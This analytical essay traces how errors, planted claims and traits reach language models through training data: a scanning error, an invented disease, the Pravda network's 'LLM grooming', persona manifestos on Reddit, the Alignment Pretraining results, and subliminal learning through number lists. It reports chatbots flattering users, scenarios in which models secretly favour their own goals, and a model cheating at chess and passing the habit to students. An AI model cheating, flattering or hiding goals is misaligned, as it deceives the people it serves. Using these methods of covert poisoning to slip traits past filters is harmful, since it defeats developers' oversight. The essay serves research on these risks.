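"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the phrase to two papers from the 1950s that were printed in columns. The software that digitized them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase later appeared in two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019, apparently through a separate confusion with scanning electron microscopy, which is a real technique. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

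To test whether models had learned the nonsense phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. From what is known about each model's training data, the researchers infer that GPT-3 most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl.

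There is good evidence that models learned the phrase, although how it reached them is an inference. But finishing a passage from an old paper tests memory. It doesn't show that a model would use the phrase when asked to describe how someone examined a sample, which is how the phrase would get into a new paper.

We can only guess whether any scientist got the phrase from a model. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist spotted it in a paper published in 2022 and commented on it that November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The paper's authors therefore can't have used ChatGPT, though GPT-3 already existed. Most of the papers found in an early search had authors from Iran. Mistranslation from Farsi or copying among fraudulent papers would produce that pattern, whereas chatbots should have spread the phrase to authors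 everywhere. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suggested that a model picked up the phrase and a network of fraudsters then plagiarized the machine-written text.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 may have learned the phrase from the same old scans as GPT-3, so its persistence also isn't evidence that they learned it from the newer papers.

People have also helped the phrase persist. When Retraction Watch asked the publisher Elsevier about a 2024 paper on cellulose made by bacteria, a spokesperson said that the journal's editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction. Articles that warn about the phrase also repeat it, and Snoswell and colleagues point out that a keyword filter would remove those warnings along with the error.

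### An invented disease

An idea's origin is much clearer when researchers plant it themselves. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they described it in two blog posts and two research reports on a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review. The name of the lead author listed on the reports translates to "lying loser". Several popular chatbots still presented bixonimania as a possible explanation for sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

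Because the disease doesn't exist, those answers must come from the planted documents, directly or through something written about them. A chatbot could have learned the name in training, or found the reports by searching the web while answering, which would leave the model unchanged. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the case as evidence that an idea can reach later models without being widespread, but that holds only if the chatbots learned the name in training.

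### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to plant political claims is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) says the network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing original. The news site Nukta reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, cited a figure of 3.6 million articles for 2024. That is about 66 articles per site per day. The Decoder found that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

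The network published so many articles for so few readers that the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that it seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". The group's inference is reasonable, but automatic republishing costs so little that an operator might do it without a clear plan.

In March 2025, NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It tested them on 15 false stories that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods about 33 percent of the time.

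This shows that chatbots repeat claims that the network also publishes, but not that they got them from the network, which had copied the stories from other sites that chatbots can also read. It also doesn't show that the claims had entered any model's training data. Some of the chatbots search the web, and a chatbot that repeated a story from early 2025 in an audit published that March almost certainly found it by searching. Asking the same questions with search switched off would separate claims found by searching from claims learned in training. Testing equally obscure false stories that the network never carried would show how much difference the network makes.

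A competing explanation is that chatbots repeat such claims mainly where reliable pages are scarce. Suppose the network publishes 100 pages about a false story. Those pages make up 1 percent of what a chatbot can find if 10,000 reliable pages cover the same subject, but 83 percent if only 20 do. Bixonimania is the extreme case, because at first only four documents had been written about it. Reliable pages are also likely to be scarce for a question about one particular false story, since reputable news outlets seldom report on events that didn't happen. If this explanation is right, the 33 percent figure is weak evidence of how chatbots answer ordinary questions about the war in Ukraine, and publishing reliable pages on neglected subjects may help more than searching for planted ones.

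### Chatbot personas and their manifestos

The spiritual themes that appear when copies of Claude talk to each other have also spread among people. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes Reddit users who believed they had awakened a conscious being in ChatGPT. They began posting on its behalf, often sharing long manifestos, mostly written by the chatbot, about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness. Many also shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", collections of information meant to restore one particular persona in a new chat or a different model. Lopez reports that many of the manifestos were explicitly intended to get these ideas into the training data of later models.

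Spread through people is better documented here than in the other cases. A model produces a text, a user posts it, and another user pastes it into another chatbot. Lopez tried a few seeds (prompts meant to produce a persona) on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the intended kind of persona. But most seeds describe that persona, so the model may only have been following instructions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) documents the copying in users' conversations. One user asked for a message that would preserve a chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot replied that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

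Lopez gathered the cases by hand, looking through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and a few other websites. This is a good way to discover a pattern, but it gives no basis for estimating how many users were affected, because Lopez was looking for accounts that fitted and could not find people who never posted about their chatbot. The post also lists heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether these are more common among the affected users than among other people who post about AI on Reddit.

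The timing of the cases is more informative, and suggests that the personas depended heavily on what one model tended to say. Lopez found almost none before January 2025, a sudden rise at the start of April and a decline from August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. Nearly all the cases involved ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o. If seeds and spores were enough to keep the personas going, people could have run them on other models, and withdrawing one should have made little difference.

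Some users were upset to find what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts. Lopez takes this as a sign that the themes arose independently in many conversations, as they would if they were an attractor for GPT-4o. But people who read the same forums can also bring the same ideas to their chatbots without remembering where they got them.

Lopez calls many of the personas parasitic because they reinforced users' false beliefs and got those users to spread them. A commenter objected that this leaves out what the users believed. The commenter argued that someone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, and that describing only how the Bible gets copied would miss why Christians copy it. Lopez replied that many users did act out of altruism or curiosity, but that the chatbots had also inflated the users' sense of importance.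 A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the parasite analogy should be judged by what it predicts.

The objection seems right about what spreads. If people share these texts because they believe the chatbot is conscious, that belief gives the texts their advantage, and the spirals spread mostly because they appear in the same texts. A persona that made the same claim in plainer language might spread just as well.

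Nobody has shown that any later model learned from the manifestos. A new model that talked constantly about spirals would be weak evidence, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 before most of these projects began, and two copies of it had already exchanged thousands of spiral emojis. A proper test would train one model with the manifestos and another without them.

### Stories about how AI behaves

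*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) applies the same kind of test to a broader idea, that AI systems are dangerous and deceptive. A model trained on thousands of stories in which an AI turns against people may come to predict that an AI would do so, and then act that way when told that it is an AI.

The researchers trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents about AI and documents that portrayed other intelligent non-human characters negatively, which affected about 9 percent of the data. The other two got the ordinary text plus documents about AI systems facing a difficult choice, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AI chose badly in one model's added documents and well in the other's. Existing AI models wrote these documents in forms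 such as news articles, research papers and science fiction.

They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. The added documents covered scenarios like those in the first column of results, but the researchers wrote none for those in the second.

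| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions they had not been written for. The bad stories raised the rate by only 6 points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. This left the model with the bad stories close to the 50 percent that random guessing would give. The bad stories may have weakened a slight preference for good behavior without creating a preference for bad behavior.

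Removing text about AI also helped, which suggests that what people already write about AI makes models answer somewhat worse. But the filter also removed neutral and favorable discussion, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to removing negative portrayals. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

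Tice and colleagues then tuned all four models in the same way, using example conversations followed by preference tuning. Much of the difference between the ordinary model and the one with the good stories remained. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34 percent of the time and the model with the good stories 9 percent. But the model with the bad stories ended up better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for tuning to remove. When they added bad stories only late in training, some of the harm persisted after tuning.

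This experiment establishes the training link for stories that AI models wrote, but it doesn't show that stories already circulating online have an effect of this size. The added documents averaged about 700 tokens, so it took about seven million of them to make up 1 percent of even this modest training set. The spiral manifestos can hardly make up such a share of a leading developer's data. The effect also depends on when the stories appear in training, which a developer can control but someone who posts manifestos on Reddit can't. Adding a tenth as many good stories at the very end of the models' first training stage worked almost as well after tuning, with a 15.2 percent rate of bad choices compared with 13.2 percent.

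### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preference from training data that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named owls more often than before. Developers can search training data for stories of evil AI, but these lists contain nothing obvious to search for.

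One explanation is that a model's words are entangled. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Zur and colleagues in which making a model more likely to say "owl" also made it more likely to say "087". Suppose an ordinary model writes 087 in 100 of 10,000 lists and one that favors owls writes it in 130. No single list looks unusual, but a student model trained on the second model's lists has to change some of its internal settings to write 087 more often. If the student is a copy of the same model, those changes also make "owl" more likely.

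A content filter checks the meaning of each text, so it misses a signal that consists of slightly altered frequencies. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, demonstrated such a signal by replacing every number in the teacher's answers with a random draw, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number in first position. In small Pythia models, these randomized lists passed on 40 to 92 percent of the effect. In OLMo models they passed on 5 to 36 percent, so the order of the numbers, or their fit with the question, must carry much of the signal there. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal.

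A student model may pick up a topic from its teacher more than an opinion about it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked to name an animal they loved, the cat-lover's students said a cat 42 percent of the time and the cat-hater's students 39 percent, compared with 8 percent for the original model. The teacher's attitude mattered more for the color crimson, which students named as their favorite 65 percent of the time if the teacher loved it and 3 percent if the teacher hated it.

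More complex habits can also pass between models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat at computer chess and trained students on its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model. Those students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible next tokens, which reveal much more than the text it wrote. In another test, the teacher answered in French when a question mentioned a woman's name. Students partly picked up the habit, answering in French for about 24 percent of such questions and never for other questions. When a student learned only from the teacher's text, which is all that web pages contain, the figure peaked at 17 percent, even with a dataset 50 times larger.

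The effect also fails in many settings:

- **Different models.** Dubiński and colleagues improved a model's letter counting through a teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student from another model family learned nothing from such answers. Tang and colleagues did find transfer between models with different origins, so a shared base is not strictly necessary. It was much weaker, however. Among the Pythia students that clearly picked up the preference, the typical gain was 35 percentage points when teacher and student shared a base model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data.
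- **Different prompts.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a student that mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it saw the same opening instructions as in training. Without those instructions, the figure was 13 percent, close to the original 9.
- **Different training methods.** Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted the whole model instead of training a small add-on, a common shortcut called LoRA. Tang and colleagues did get it with whole-model training, but in a far smaller model.

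Ordinary recirculation through the web seems to transmit such signals poorly, because a crawl mixes the output of many unrelated models, and people edit and paraphrase much of it. The risk is greater when a developer trains a new model directly on the output of an earlier one with the same base model.

Selection may be a more worrying route, because it can work between unrelated models. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) had a small model choose, from 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers, the 25,000 that best matched an instruction to be extremely flattering. Earlier work with this method had found that the selected pairs looked unrelated to the instruction. Training on the 25,000 pairs still made models more flattering, including models from other families. A developer who lets one model choose another's training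 data could therefore pass on a trait without anyone writing suspicious text.

Developers can look for such signals by searching for the instruction that best explains a whole dataset, rather than reading each text separately. Hu and colleagues tested this on number lists from teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 attempts, the instruction they recovered named the right animal. The method also worked on data that had failed to pass the preference on to student models, so a dataset can carry a trait that goes unnoticed until someone trains a more receptive model on it.
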